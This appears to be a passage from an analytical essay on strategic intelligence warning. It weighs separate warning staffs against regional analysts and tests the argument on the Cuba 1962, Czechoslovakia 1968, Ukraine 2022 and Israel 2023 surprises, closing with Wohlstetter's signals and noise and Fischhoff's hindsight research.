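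McManis doubted in 1983 that automation alone would help. He expected faster tools, added to the existing way of working, to make the analyst "a better processor of data, not a better analyst of information". He wanted the agencies to work out what analysts needed to do before automating what they already did.

An analyst who asks an automated summary program what has changed since yesterday will get a faster version of the daily bulletin, which also tends to leave out whatever is old, doubtful or unchanged. If he instead asks which reports from the past year might be connected with this morning's, the program may find relevant older reports, such as those about the flatcars.

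## Whether a separate warning staff solves the problem

If a daily deadline leaves analysts no time to reread old reports, managers can give that job to people who have no such deadline. The United States had an office of this kind from 1954, and Grabo worked in it. In a handbook chapter written in August 1970, she listed six advantages of a separate warning office, then argued that its disadvantages could be serious enough to make it almost useless.

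### From checklist officers to a permanent staff

After the Communist coup in Prague in February 1948, British and American analysts looked for signs that the Soviet army was about to seize Berlin. According to *The Next War*, a history of indications intelligence in Canada and among its allies, the British shared a checklist of such signs. The Americans expanded it to 112 indicators, and the British then cut it to 81.

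Deciding who should do the watching took longer. Early in 1949 the State Department suggested a joint committee, but the CIA resisted because it considered this its own task. Later that year the agencies' joint advisory committee settled for a weaker arrangement, in which each agency would name two "Check List officers" to follow the evidence and meet informally. By January 1950 the Army thought this was not enough. The State Department agreed, arguing that people from different agencies had to compare the items and evaluate them together. Officials were still negotiating the charter of a new committee when North Korea attacked.

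The Watch Committee that emerged from the war's first months was a meeting of senior officers, usually held weekly. In 1954 it acquired a full-time staff, the National Indications Center, which had 25 people when Patton described it in *The Monitoring of War Indicators*. A committee under Huntington Sheldon of the CIA had first reviewed the warning system at length. One analyst thought the outcome of that review might affect the balance of power between the agencies, so the agencies had some reason to care how strong the new office became.

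### What a separate office could do

The advantages Grabo listed address several problems with daily reporting. The centre was small and had no regional divisions, so reports from Cuba and Berlin could reach the same desk. Its analysts could spend all their time on possible signs of attack. The centre could quickly move people from a quiet area to a threatened one, and one analyst could follow a problem that spanned two regions. Staff who stayed for years remembered crises that few others had worked on. The centre also had a meeting room and secretaries, so the agencies could use it to exchange information in a hurry.

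The last advantage was that the centre provided one more check that nobody had overlooked something important. Its analysts were free "in theory" to work without the restraints of a large organisation. Grabo had used the same qualification when she said the centre could bring all the information together.

She wrote that nearly everyone who had investigated the system, officially or not, thought a separate office was worth having. People with long experience of warning work were less enthusiastic, and most of them leaned towards keeping the best analysts in the regional offices.

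### How the office lost its voice

Analysts at the centre ran into trouble when they put anything in writing. In 1950 the agencies hardly coordinated their papers, but by 1970 almost everything needed their agreement. A warning paper therefore went to each agency for review, often by people who had already published an opinion on the subject.

Suppose the agencies have told their readers that ten divisions on a border are there for an exercise. An analyst at the centre, after rereading six months of reports, concludes that they are probably there to attack. To approve his paper, the reviewers would have to contradict what they had already published. Grabo thought a dissenting opinion had at best a slight chance of being approved.

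The centre was also badly placed to argue its case. It had no representative at the top of the system, and many people had never heard of it. It had no printing shop and could not distribute its papers widely. Even in an emergency, it had to go through another agency to ask someone in the field to check a report. Other offices often left its analysts out of working groups on subjects they knew well.

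Able people did not stay long under these conditions. An experienced analyst might see his work repeatedly rewritten or rejected by people junior to him. Grabo thought the best work was likely to come from analysts on assignments of one or two years, but when they left, the centre lost the continuity that was supposed to be one of its strengths.

She concluded that no warning office at all was better than one staffed by timid, lazy or uninterested analysts. A weak office can make officials think that someone has done the work, whereas without an office they at least know that nobody is keeping the file.

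The centre also had trouble getting information about American actions. In 1954 the National Security Council ruled that the Watch Committee should receive all the significant information it needed, including news of American diplomatic and military moves, and that the president would settle any disputes. According to Grabo, indications analysts learned of the Soviet missiles at once during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, but they could not find out about American deployments to Florida, which thousands of servicemen and their families knew about. Months later, officials still refused to give intelligence analysts the dates of these deployments for a study of what Moscow might have noticed. Without those dates, an analyst cannot tell which Soviet actions were responses to American ones.

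Grabo's remedies depended heavily on senior officials. She wanted them to ask whether anyone held a minority view and to make sure the warning staff received sensitive information. She also suggested rotating most analysts through the office while keeping a few for longer, and identifying talented warning analysts who could return in a crisis. Her advice is sensible, but busy officials have little reason to consult a small warning office in a quiet year.

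### Two attempts to repair it

The complaints continued after Grabo wrote her chapter. *Changes in the Strategic Warning Mechanism* (1975), an internal memorandum, mentions a series of critical studies that began in late 1972. On 3 March 1975 a Strategic Warning Staff replaced both the Watch Committee and the National Indications Center. The new staff had places for ten analysts from seven agencies and services.

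The new staff had fewer people and a narrower task, which was to warn of military action abroad by the Soviet Union, its Warsaw Pact allies, China or North Korea. That definition would have excluded the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel, which had surprised American analysts seventeen months earlier, although it could have covered Soviet moves in response. A narrow task lets a small staff concentrate on the most serious dangers. Ten people may also be enough, since Grabo thought that a handful of analysts usually did the useful warning work in a crisis.

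By 1983 the agencies also had a National Intelligence Officer for Warning. McManis, who then held the post, had agreed with William Casey, the director of central intelligence, to work mainly on "problems of process" rather than on keeping a file. He ran seminars and helped plan training, because many middle managers and analysts no longer knew about past crises. He also found that coordination between agencies tended to suppress alternative analyses, which the 1975 reform had been meant to avoid.

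In July 1992 Robert Gates, the second Director of Central Intelligence after Casey, tried again. In his memorandum *Warning* (1992), he moved the national warning staff into the warning officer's office and limited the system to dangers no more than six months away. The table compares the 1975 and 1992 rules with Grabo's complaints.

| Grabo's complaint in 1970 | Strategic Warning Staff, 1975 | Warning officer, 1992 |
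|---|---|---|
| The agencies could dilute or block its papers | The staff could give its own interpretation and note major disagreements | The officer could add a personal assessment if the agreed one seemed incomplete or misleading |
| It had no reliable route to senior readers | The general in charge could send a notice straight to the president if time was short | Reports would go quickly to the agency heads, but the director decided whether policymakers saw them |
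| It was isolated from the agencies | The staff worked beside the military's national intelligence centre | Each major agency would have its own warning element and would have to answer warnings in writing |
| It had low status | A major general oversaw it and advised the director | Gates promised the officer more authority but declined to create a more senior post |

Gates wrote that the warning system must not exist "in isolation from and parallel to" the other analysts and collectors. He also wanted to ensure that nobody could simply dismiss its warnings. Grabo had complained of both problems 22 years earlier, so the 1975 reform had evidently not solved them.

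The requirement for written answers was probably the best idea in either plan. In the example of the ten divisions, the agencies would have had to explain why they still believed the divisions were on an exercise, and the warning officer would have passed their answers to the director. The requirement would have stopped an agency from defeating a warning by ignoring it, though the agency could still have been wrong.

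Both documents are plans, however, so neither can show how often anyone used these powers. The 1975 memorandum dates from three days after the new staff began work, and Gates's describes what he wanted to happen.

### When every analyst is responsible for warning

The opposite approach is to leave warning to the analysts who already cover each country. In guidance quoted in a Kent School editor's note, the CIA's analytic directorate said that "every analyst is a warning analyst" and that sound analytic methods were the best assurance of good warning.

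Making the analysts who already cover each country responsible for warning avoids much of what went wrong at the National Indications Center. The analyst who covers an army is likely to notice when it does something odd. He has colleagues who know the country, officials already read his work, and he does not need another agency's permission to publish.

Warning is only one of the current analyst's duties, and an analyst with several duties will usually do the one with a deadline first. Euan Davis, who ran the centre in the early 1970s, wrote that other current analysts were also expected to think about indications, but that this was the warning analyst's "sole obligation". If everyone is responsible for warning, it may also be hard to establish who should have reread the March reports.

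A regional analyst may also have to argue against his own earlier judgment. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024) says that conventional analysis settles on the most likely outcome and maintains it as an "analytic line", while warning requires attention to what is possible. If the regional analyst in the example of the ten divisions wrote the report that called them an exercise, he would be looking for evidence that he had misled his readers.

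Proctor drew on the literature, discussions with eleven people from the intelligence agencies, and a workshop. He had been the senior analyst for the Defense Warning Network, the Pentagon's warning organisation, and acknowledged that he could not be completely impartial. His work is good evidence of what warning specialists believe about their job, but it cannot show that they do it better than regional analysts.

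Jack Davis, the CIA veteran who wanted regional offices to do most warning work, acknowledged that their analysts could seem to be discrediting their colleagues' conclusions. He therefore wanted to keep some specialised offices, including the National Intelligence Officer for Warning. These offices would produce independent warnings and let regional analysts work for a time away from the pressures of their home office.

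Grabo and Jack Davis thus disagreed less than their starting points suggest. Grabo worked in a separate office but wanted its people to mix more with everyone else. Davis favoured the regional offices but thought their analysts sometimes needed time away from them. An agency could satisfy both by having a few people keep the file permanently and lending them regional analysts for six months or a year at a time.

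### What happened to the warnings

The Korean War comes closest to a direct comparison, because a specialised committee and the ordinary estimators were judging the same threat. Both were wrong about Chinese intervention in late October 1950, so the committee's separate status had not improved its judgment. The committee changed its view in mid-November, but two days before the main Chinese offensive the estimators still expected only holding operations.

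By then the committee seems to have understood the danger better than the estimators did, but it did not change their minds. This is a single case, and the description of the committee's judgment comes from Grabo, who worked for it. The committee also had no full-time staff of its own until 1954, so the case is a better test of separate judgment than of a separate office.

Euan Davis claimed a later success for the warning machinery, which he said had reported several weeks before the invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 that the Soviet Union was militarily prepared to intervene if its leaders considered this necessary. That was useful, but it didn't establish whether they would intervene. Davis also had a stake in the claim, since he used it to argue that warning work was reasonably cheap insurance.

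He was more candid about the drawbacks of frequent warnings. Analysts had warned repeatedly about North Korea in the year before June 1950, and each time the activity near the border had turned out to be preparation for manoeuvres. A separate office may be especially prone to this problem because its analysts have little else to report and its readers may know it only from false alarms.

The record of the regional analysts is also hard to judge. Jack Davis credited ordinary analytic work with helping the United States to defuse preparations for war between India and Pakistan in the early 1990s, but nobody can be sure that war would have broken out without the warning. The same kind of analysts missed India's nuclear tests in 1998, and their warnings about al-Qaeda before September 2001 did not lead to adequate defences.

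Almost all of this evidence is testimony from people who worked in one system or the other. Proctor found that researchers had studied intelligence failures at length but had rarely examined successes in detail. To compare the two arrangements fairly, researchers would need a list of every warning each issued, including false ones, and a record of who read them. Without these, the case for a separate staff rests mainly on the time it gives analysts to keep a file. That is a real advantage, but there is no good evidence that officials paid more attention to the staff's findings.

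### After the 2025 reorganisation

The post of National Intelligence Officer for Warning no longer exists. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, is generally reported to have abolished it in 2011. The Defense Department kept its own specialists in the Defense Warning Network, which had a handbook and training staff.

The largest recent change was at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American agencies. On 20 August 2025 ODNI (2025) announced that it would shrink by more than 40 per cent by the end of the fiscal year. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the reorganisation gave the figure as nearly 50 per cent. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported a fall from nearly 2,000 employees in February to about 1,300 after the reorganisation, a cut of about 35 per cent. ODNI has since listed a 40 per cent cut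 among its achievements.

The closure of the Strategic Futures Group also ended its *Global Trends* report, which had appeared every four years. According to the fact sheet, a draft of the 2025 edition broke professional standards and ran counter to the president's priorities. Former officials told the *New York Times*, as repeated in Straight Arrow's *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, that the report's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. The two sides disagree about whether the analysis was sound, but both describe a long-range report that conflicted with current policy.

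ODNI kept the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint estimates, and gave it work from several centres that ODNI was cutting back. ODNI also told its research agency to invest in near-term problems instead of long-term concepts that might never prove relevant. Both decisions could leave less room for slow research, although the council's analysts might benefit from having more specialists nearby.

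The fact sheet does not mention a warning officer or a warning staff. It announces that the National Intelligence University will no longer be a separate institution and that its intelligence programmes will move to the National Defense University. Proctor wrote his monograph at the National Intelligence University, which had offered a graduate certificate in strategic warning. If that course does not survive the move, analysts will have one fewer place to learn about crises that happened before they joined.

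## Four cases: Cuba 1962, Czechoslovakia 1968, Ukraine 2022 and Israel 2023

Grabo bases her argument on past crises, and four crises are especially useful for testing it. She worked on two, Cuba in 1962 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. The other two, Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and Hamas's attack on Israel in 2023, came long after she retired. For each case we can ask which signs accumulated and for how long, what officials learned from daily reporting, whether anyone compiled the record, and what followed.

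An agency can fail to put its reports together, or it can put them together and not believe the result. Better files make it easier to connect reports, but they do little to persuade a reader who has already ruled out an attack.

### Cuba, 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began secretly shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba. An American U-2 spy plane photographed them on 14 October, and President Kennedy learned of them two days later. Lehman (1962) then reviewed the CIA's handling of the evidence step by step for the agency's director in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*. Lehman was a senior officer in the current intelligence office, so he had some reason to judge it leniently. The agency's inspector general covered much of the same ground, a little more critically, in *Handling of Intelligence Information During the Cuban Arms Build-up* (CIA, 1962).

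The earliest sign Lehman found was a personal message that the Americans intercepted on 11 April. The recipient was a Russian in Cuba who had previously been at Kapustin Yar, a Soviet missile test range. Editors did not consider this solid or important enough to publish by itself, and they were probably right, but a warning analyst should keep such items.

In July the president received a mistaken interpretation of another sign. The President's Intelligence Checklist, forerunner of the President's Daily Brief, reported that Raúl Castro, Cuba's defence minister, was in Moscow and probably asking for more advanced weapons. On 19 July its writers noted that he had left without the usual publicity or communiqué, and took this as a good sign that the visit had been unproductive. In fact he had gone to settle the terms of the missile deployment. The lack of publicity was ambiguous in July, but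 an analyst who reconsidered it in August, when Soviet ships were arriving in record numbers, might have wondered whether the visit had really failed.

The ships began to arrive in the last week of July. Analysts gradually noticed that they behaved like ships carrying arms to other countries, that security was tighter than usual, that some came from Baltic ports instead of the Black Sea, and that some were passenger ships.

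Daily reporting on this part of the build-up was good. On 4 August Kennedy read that eleven Soviet ships were on their way, probably with arms, and on 9 August that some 32 vessels were involved. By 27 September the Checklist's writers had a running count of more than 100 voyages since mid-July, about 85 of them probably carrying military cargo. A daily report can therefore give a cumulative total if its editors keep one.

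The CIA's more widely circulated bulletin needed the agreement of other agencies, and a disagreement with the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) delayed, from 3 to 9 August, its first item on the build-up. On 29 August the DIA was still attributing the shipping mainly to trade. That day General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, cited the DIA's account to challenge the Checklist's statement about arms.

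The CIA did assemble the evidence at this stage, in a memorandum of 22 August. The memorandum described the arrival of thousands of personnel, the guarded unloading of cargo and the eviction of Cubans from construction sites, and concluded that "clearly something new and different is taking place". The Watch Committee took up Cuba later that month.

John McCone, the agency's director, went further and told senior officials on 10 August that the Soviet Union might put medium-range ballistic missiles in Cuba. He raised the possibility with Kennedy on 23 August. On 29 August a U-2 photographed anti-aircraft missile sites in western Cuba. McCone, on holiday on the Riviera, cabled that such costly defences might be there to hide offensive missiles.

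The inspector general looked for information that only McCone had seen and found none. According to him, the CIA's analysts and estimators had never asked whether anyone would build such an expensive defence against a vague threat of invasion. This supports Euan Davis's view that warning depends on the question the analyst asks. But McCone first made his guess before the missile units had set out, when there was no evidence about them to file.

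The evidence also concerned both Cuba and the Soviet Union, which different specialists covered. Analysts of Soviet policy were watching Berlin, where Moscow was hinting at a confrontation late in the year. The CIA's chief current analyst on Cuba worked in its Latin America division. He was well placed to judge a refugee's story from a Cuban port, but perhaps less so to judge intercepted messages in which Soviet forces in Eastern Europe sought volunteers for Cuba. The Checklist reported these messages on 21 September, and its writers admitted that they were puzzled. If specialists on both countries had read the report together, they might have asked why an aid programme needed so many Soviet soldiers.

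### What the CIA could not publish

From the middle of August, CIA analysts worked under growing limits on what they could print about Cuba.

| Limit | In force | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Check with the photographic centre | From about 14 August | Publishing reports of missile bases before the centre had compared them with photographs |
| White House ban | From about 6 September | Printing anything about offensive weapons in Cuba in publications that left the CIA |
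| PSALM, a formal control system | 12 to 22 October | Passing such intelligence outside each agency, except to individual presidential advisers |

After more than 200 false reports of missiles, McCone sensibly told his staff to check new reports against every source, especially aerial photographs. The instruction was passed on by word of mouth, and by the time it reached the chief analyst on Cuba, he understood it as a ban on printing anything that photographs could verify but had not yet verified.

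Between mid-August and mid-October, the current intelligence office formally asked the photographic centre to check 25 reports that might point to offensive weapons. Each time, the centre either found nothing or had no suitable photographs. Only the first answer was evidence against a report. Between 29 August and 14 October, no U-2 photographed the area around San Cristóbal, where the first missiles went.

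On 8 September the Chinese shot down a U-2, and officials did not want to lose another. Two days later Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, objected to the CIA's plan for long flights over both Cuban territory and international waters. Officials replaced it with four shorter flights that avoided known anti-aircraft sites, and bad weather delayed the last of them until 7 October. The CIA also had not asked to revisit western Cuba. Few of the analysts waiting for confirmation were cleared to know where the planes were going.

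The White House ban followed the discovery of an unfamiliar missile site at Banes, in eastern Cuba. Kennedy wanted nothing printed about the site until experts had identified it. About a week later they concluded that it was for short-range coastal defence, but by then the ban covered all offensive weapons in Cuba, and it stayed in force. Kennedy ordered the PSALM system in October, after photographs of crated Soviet bombers reached Washington. The week of secrecy that Grabo described, from the identification of the missiles on 15 October to Kennedy's broadcast on the 22nd, therefore came at the end of more than a month of restrictions.

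The first two limits did not stop raw reports from reaching readers throughout the intelligence agencies, and they did not apply to the Checklist. The agency printed only ten copies of it, according to another released copy of the inspector general's survey, the CIA's *Handling of Raw Intelligence Information During Cuban Arms Build-up*. But the Checklist's writers took most of their Cuban news from a daily summary that complied with the ban, and nobody had told them that in August Kennedy and his advisers had discussed a possible missile base. As a result, the Checklist did not hint at the missiles, although its writers were free to mention them.

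### How two convoys became a target

Between 23 August and 14 October the CIA distributed 85 reports of suspected missile activity in Cuba. The inspector general singled out eight as especially significant. All eight went out after 19 September, and none appeared in the daily publications.

A refugee described a convoy he had seen in Havana on the night of 12 September 1962. Soviet drivers were pulling trailers 65 to 70 feet long, carrying canvas-covered objects that looked like missiles. His sketches matched photographs of a Soviet surface-to-surface missile. The CIA distributed his account on 21 September. Six days later it received a report of a convoy heading towards San Cristóbal on 17 September. Analysts compared the two accounts and tentatively concluded that both observers had seen the same convoy. Between 1 and 3 October they prepared a card asking for photographs of the area.

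This closely resembles the flatcar example. Either report alone could have been treated as one more doubtful sighting, but together they identified a weapon and a place. The group that chose targets for the U-2 had kept a card file on Cuba since 20 August, where it could combine the two reports.

The file raised the analysts' suspicions, but they requested photographs instead of issuing a warning. According to Lehman, they believed they had done their duty by asking for the flight. The officials who approved such flights probably first heard of the suspicion on 9 October. Lehman thought Kennedy might have learned of suspicious activity near San Cristóbal at most slightly more than a week sooner without the ban. Even constant photography could not have shown missile equipment there before about 17 September.

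Analysts and estimators also had trouble believing what they read. On 19 September the agencies approved an estimate that a missile base in Cuba would be incompatible with Soviet policy as they understood it. No reliable sighting had reached Washington by then, but Lehman thought the estimators had misjudged how much risk Moscow would accept and given too little weight to the speed of the build-up. The significant reports began to arrive the next day, yet nobody revised the estimate.

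Sherman Kent, whose office had drafted the estimate, told the inspector general that he had personally reviewed a selection of recent reports on 13 October, the day before the U-2 flight, and found no reason to change his mind.

The same disbelief affected the raw reports. A source saw rockets more than 20 metres long come ashore at the port of Mariel on 19 September. The report went out with a comment from CIA headquarters that he had more likely seen anti-aircraft missiles, which are about 10 metres long.

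The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviewed the agencies' performance for Kennedy, put more weight on the failure to assemble the evidence. In its report of February 1963, reprinted in the CIA's *The Aftermath*, the board complained that Kennedy and his advisers never received cumulative assessments of the signs. It listed 35 examples available between May and October, and thought the agencies' handling of such signs might be the most serious flaw in the whole system. It also blamed the firm belief that Moscow would not take the risk.

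The signs were hard to pick out. After the crisis a three-man team searched about 9,500 reports and intercepts and selected 138. The board was probably right that a periodic list would have helped, but it might not have been enough. Kent had several of the signs in front of him during his review on 13 October and still did not believe them. The CIA's later Bayesian replay suggests that a formal calculation might have done better, though the replay had the benefit of hindsight.

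### Czechoslovakia, 1968

The Soviet Union took longer to prepare its invasion of Czechoslovakia and did so much more openly. Alexander Dubček became the country's party leader in January 1968 and began to relax censorship and party control, which alarmed Moscow. On 7–8 May some of the units that later invaded mobilised and moved to the border. In June, Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia for an exercise, and the last of them did not leave until early August. On 23 July Moscow announced a large supply exercise in the western Soviet Union, for which it called up reservists and took civilian trucks during the harvest. The invasion began late on 20 August.

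For more than three months, Soviet forces could have attacked at fairly short notice but did not. The daily news during that time gave reasons both to expect an attack and to doubt one. At the end of July and the beginning of August, Soviet and Czechoslovak leaders met at Čierna nad Tisou and then Bratislava, where they signed a friendly declaration. Many Western officials thought the crisis was over. A daily report in early August would naturally have concentrated on the agreement, although large forces were still close to the border.

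American agencies had much, but not all, of the military record. A House committee later found that they had lost track of a Soviet formation in northern Poland for about two weeks in August. Some critical signs also never got past the analysts, as Grabo complained. Even so, according to Euan Davis, the warning system had reported weeks before the invasion that Soviet forces were ready to intervene if their leaders chose to.

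This is why Grabo thought misjudgment did more damage than missing reports. Officials who knew about the troops could explain them as an attempt to frighten Dubček. That explanation was plausible, as Zlotnick's example of the great power and its small neighbour shows. Moscow publicised the July exercise, which suggests it wanted people to notice. But taking men and trucks from the harvest was a large sacrifice if Moscow only meant to make a threat.

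The Soviet leadership does not seem to have made its final decision to invade until about 17 August. Until then, even a complete file could have shown only that Moscow had prepared an invasion and might well order it. That would still have been strategic warning by Grabo's definition, but it would not have satisfied officials who wanted to know whether Moscow had decided.

Richard Helms, the CIA's director, later recalled telling President Johnson on 20 August that an unusual meeting of the Soviet leadership probably concerned an invasion. Johnson thought the Russians were discussing planned arms talks with the United States. That evening the Soviet ambassador came to the White House and told him the invasion was under way. Johnson had no intention of defending Czechoslovakia, so an earlier warning would mainly have given NATO's commanders time to prepare in case the fighting spread.

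### Ukraine, 2022

Russia built up its forces against Ukraine over almost a year, with a long pause. In March and April 2021 it gathered more than 100,000 troops near the border and in Crimea, which it had seized in 2014. It described the movements as exercises, and on 22 April announced that the troops would go home. Many did, but one army based in Siberia left heavy equipment at a training ground near Voronezh, much closer to Ukraine than to its garrisons. American officials estimated in early May that some 80,000 troops were still in the wider border area.

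As in the example of the ten divisions, anyone who followed only the changes would have missed the part of the threat that remained. Russia could bring the soldiers back much faster than it could move all their vehicles across the country again.

The equipment alone did not prove that Russia would invade. Moscow said it would stay for a large exercise planned for September, and the exercise took place. But in July President Vladimir Putin had published a long essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and in the autumn more units moved towards Ukraine when they might have been expected to return to base. Each of these developments made the others harder to explain as routine.

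In October senior officials told President Biden that Russia appeared to be planning a major invasion. He sent William Burns, the CIA's director, to Moscow in early November, and American officials began to warn allies. *The Washington Post* published some of the evidence in early December, including an estimate that the attack might involve up to 175,000 troops. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, the Army War College article, dates the American and British warnings to three months before the invasion. Late signs, including field hospitals near the border on 19 February, confirmed a judgment both governments had already made. Russia invaded on 24 February.

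Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the accumulated intelligence did produce strategic warning, and officials acted on it. They prepared sanctions, sent weapons, moved diplomats out of Kyiv and published some of their intelligence to make it harder for Russia to invent a pretext, but they did not prevent the war. They were also much better at judging whether Russia would attack than how the war would go, and many expected Kyiv to fall within days.

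The accumulated record's contribution is hard to judge because the Americans also had secret intelligence about Russian planning, which an analyst with only troop counts and photographs would have lacked. They also succeeded without a national warning officer, a post that had disappeared about ten years earlier.

France and Germany heard the American warnings and could see much of the same build-up, but the invasion still surprised them. The War College article attributes this to their refusal to believe that Putin was serious about invading. General Thierry Burkhard, head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that his country's services had thought conquering Ukraine would be too costly for Russia. Their estimate of the cost was right, but they wrongly assumed that Putin shared it. Ukraine's leaders also played down the danger in public until shortly before the invasion, partly because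 they feared economic panic.

### Israel, 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian group that controlled Gaza, broke through Israel's border defences in dozens of places. Its fighters and others who crossed with them killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israel had held a version of the attack plan for more than a year, which described a rocket barrage, drones to disable the cameras and automatic guns along the border, and a mass crossing by paraglider, on motorcycles and on foot. The Israelis called the document "Jericho Wall", a name that the War College article mistakenly gives to the Hamas operation.

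From late 2020, Hamas had also practised openly, holding large exercises with other armed groups and publishing videos of some of them, including mock raids on Israeli positions. Soldiers who watched the border cameras reported training near the fence and other unusual activity. After enough exercises, another one looked normal, and each report could be filed as routine.

The article attributes the dismissal of the plan to Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence service. According to press accounts based on internal messages, the unit also produced the clearest warning. In July 2023 one of its analysts noticed that a day-long Hamas exercise closely followed the plan and told colleagues. An officer in the division responsible for Gaza praised the work but called the scenario "totally imaginative".

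The analyst had done what Grabo recommended by using a new report to show that an old document mattered more than people had thought. The officer accepted that the exercise had taken place, but doubted that Hamas could do, or would try to do, what it was practising. It is less clear how many of his superiors ever saw the plan and the exercise side by side.

The Israeli military's own inquiries, published in February 2025, describe a long-standing belief that Hamas was deterred and preferred calm in Gaza, and border plans that assumed much smaller raids. Intelligence officers had received information about a large invasion over several years but treated it as unrealistic. Hamas had encouraged this view by staying out of two rounds of fighting between Israel and another Gaza group, Islamic Jihad, and its restraint was taken as evidence of deterrence.

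The night before the attack, dozens of Hamas members activated Israeli SIM cards in their phones, and there were several other signs of unusual activity. Senior officers discussed these signs before dawn. They had seen similar activations in the past without an attack, and they also worried that reacting too visibly could expose a source. They asked for more checks and planned to talk again in the morning, but the attack began at about half past six.

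Those officers assumed that Hamas did not want war when they judged the night's ambiguous signs. If they had started from the plan and the July exercise, the same signs would have looked much worse. A cumulative file might have helped them, but only if they had been willing to take the plan seriously.

A panel of senior officers led by Sami Turgeman, a retired general, reviewed the inquiries and reported in November 2025. It judged several of them inadequate and criticised the military's failure to act on the plan. The War College article notes that after the surprise attack of 1973, Israel's Agranat Commission recommended reforms to bring more dissenting opinions into intelligence analysis. Fifty years later the July analyst could dissent, but the division's officers did not have to change their plans in response.

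### Putting the record together and believing it

*Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* (Proctor, 2025), a review of a book of sixteen recent cases, explains how the book's editors divide warning failures into two types. In Type A, the intelligence service fails to detect and communicate the threat, and in Type B, policymakers do not act on the warning. This division helps assign responsibility, but it hides an important part of the Cuban and Israeli cases, in which some analysts had connected the evidence but other people in the intelligence system did not accept their conclusions.

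Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, judges a warning separately on its analysis, whether it reached the right people, and how decision-makers received it. A warning can partly succeed on each. The table adapts this framework to the four cases, counting analysts and officers as well as political leaders among the people who had to believe the warning.

| Case | Did anyone put the record together? | Did it reach people who could act? | Did they believe it? |
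|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, the missiles | Partly, by early October | Mainly as a request for photographs | Mostly not until 15 October |
| Czechoslovakia | Largely | In part | They accepted the preparations but doubted the invasion |
| Ukraine, United States and Britain | Yes, by the autumn of 2021 | Yes | Yes |
| Ukraine, France and Germany | They had much of it, and the allied warnings | Yes | No |
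| Israel | At least one analyst did, in July 2023 | It reached the Gaza division, but how far beyond is unclear | No |

The agencies did not simply lack evidence in any of the surprises, although better files would have helped in Cuba and probably in Israel. Disbelief was present in all of them. This pattern fits Grabo's view of 1968 better than it fits the simplest version of her argument, in which the main danger is that nobody rereads the reports.

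The two problems can also make each other worse. The CIA's analysts thought missiles in Cuba unlikely, so they labelled the 20-metre rockets as something else, which left less evidence of missiles in the file. Similarly, an officer who regards each exercise as routine will see no reason to compare it with a plan from the year before.

Proctor also reports that the sixteen cases generally support Erik Dahl, a scholar of surprise attack who argues that officials are much more likely to act on detailed tactical warning than on general strategic warning. Cuba partly fits. The flight over San Cristóbal resulted from two refugee reports that named a weapon and a place, not from McCone's argument that the air defences must be hiding something. It took place within about two weeks of the second report's arrival. Much of a warning file's value may therefore lie in helping collectors decide where to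 look. Ukraine is a partial exception, since Washington began to act months before the last tactical signs.

### What four chosen cases cannot prove

These are all famous cases in which the dangerous event happened, so they cannot show how often similar signs accumulate and lead to nothing. Suppose that for every four build-ups that ended in an attack, 36 did not. An analyst who recognised all 40 and predicted an attack each time would be right only 10 per cent of the time. How a build-up is classified also depends on when we judge it. Russia's build-up in the spring of 2021 would have counted as one that led to nothing in May of that year, but as one that ended in an attack after Russia invaded Ukraine the following February.

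The same problem affects the praise dissenters receive. General James Williams, a former director of the DIA, wrote in his foreword to Grabo's 2002 book that accurate and timely warning has most often come from a minority viewpoint. McCone and the Israeli analyst are good examples. But people rarely write histories of minority warnings that turned out to be wrong, so an official cannot judge from four cases how much weight to give the next one.

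The cases also do not show that cumulative analysis caused the one clear success. To show that, we would need to compare agencies that had similar information but differed in whether they kept such files. The different reactions to the build-up around Ukraine come closest to this comparison, but the Americans and British probably had better secret sources than the French and Germans. They may also have had a more accurate view of Putin.

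The evidence is uneven as well. For Cuba, there are internal reviews, written within months of the crisis, that give the dates on which reports arrived. Much of what we know about the warnings on Ukraine comes from officials who had reason to be proud of them, and the Israeli inquiries are the military's account of its own failure. Proctor mentions an older complaint that case studies focus too much on failures and on American experience. Three of these four cases are mainly failures, and in three, most of the evidence concerns American agencies.

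## How an accumulated file can mislead

People who study a past surprise know which reports mattered, unlike the analysts who received them at the time. This difference is central to the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She called the true signs of the Japanese attack "signals" and the irrelevant or misleading information around them "noise". In her view, the Americans had plenty of signals in 1941 but could distinguish them from the noise only afterwards.

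### Signals, noise and hindsight

In September 1941 Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships lay in each. American codebreakers had translated the message by October. After the attack it looked like preparation for a bombing raid. But at the time Japanese officials were also asking about ships at Manila, Panama and the American west coast, and some American officers thought Tokyo just wanted shorter reports.

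*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* gives two more examples. Shortly before the attack, the Americans stopped hearing radio traffic from Japan's aircraft carriers. Edward Layton, the Pacific Fleet's intelligence officer, reasonably assumed they were in home waters, because carriers at sea usually showed a different radio pattern. At 7:02 on the morning of the attack, radar operators reported a group of aircraft, and the duty officer, also reasonably, took them for American bombers arriving from the mainland.

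Wohlstetter's argument counts against a larger file, because an analyst who keeps more signals also keeps more noise. Grabo would answer that the analyst should keep doubtful items until later reports help to sort them. This justifies keeping the file, but it doesn't settle when the analyst has enough evidence to raise an alarm.

Hindsight also affects how we judge the method. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. People who did not know the result put the probability of a British victory at about 34 per cent on average, compared with about 57 per cent among those told that the British had won. Knowing the result also changed which details people considered relevant. In a further experiment, the effect persisted when Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the result.

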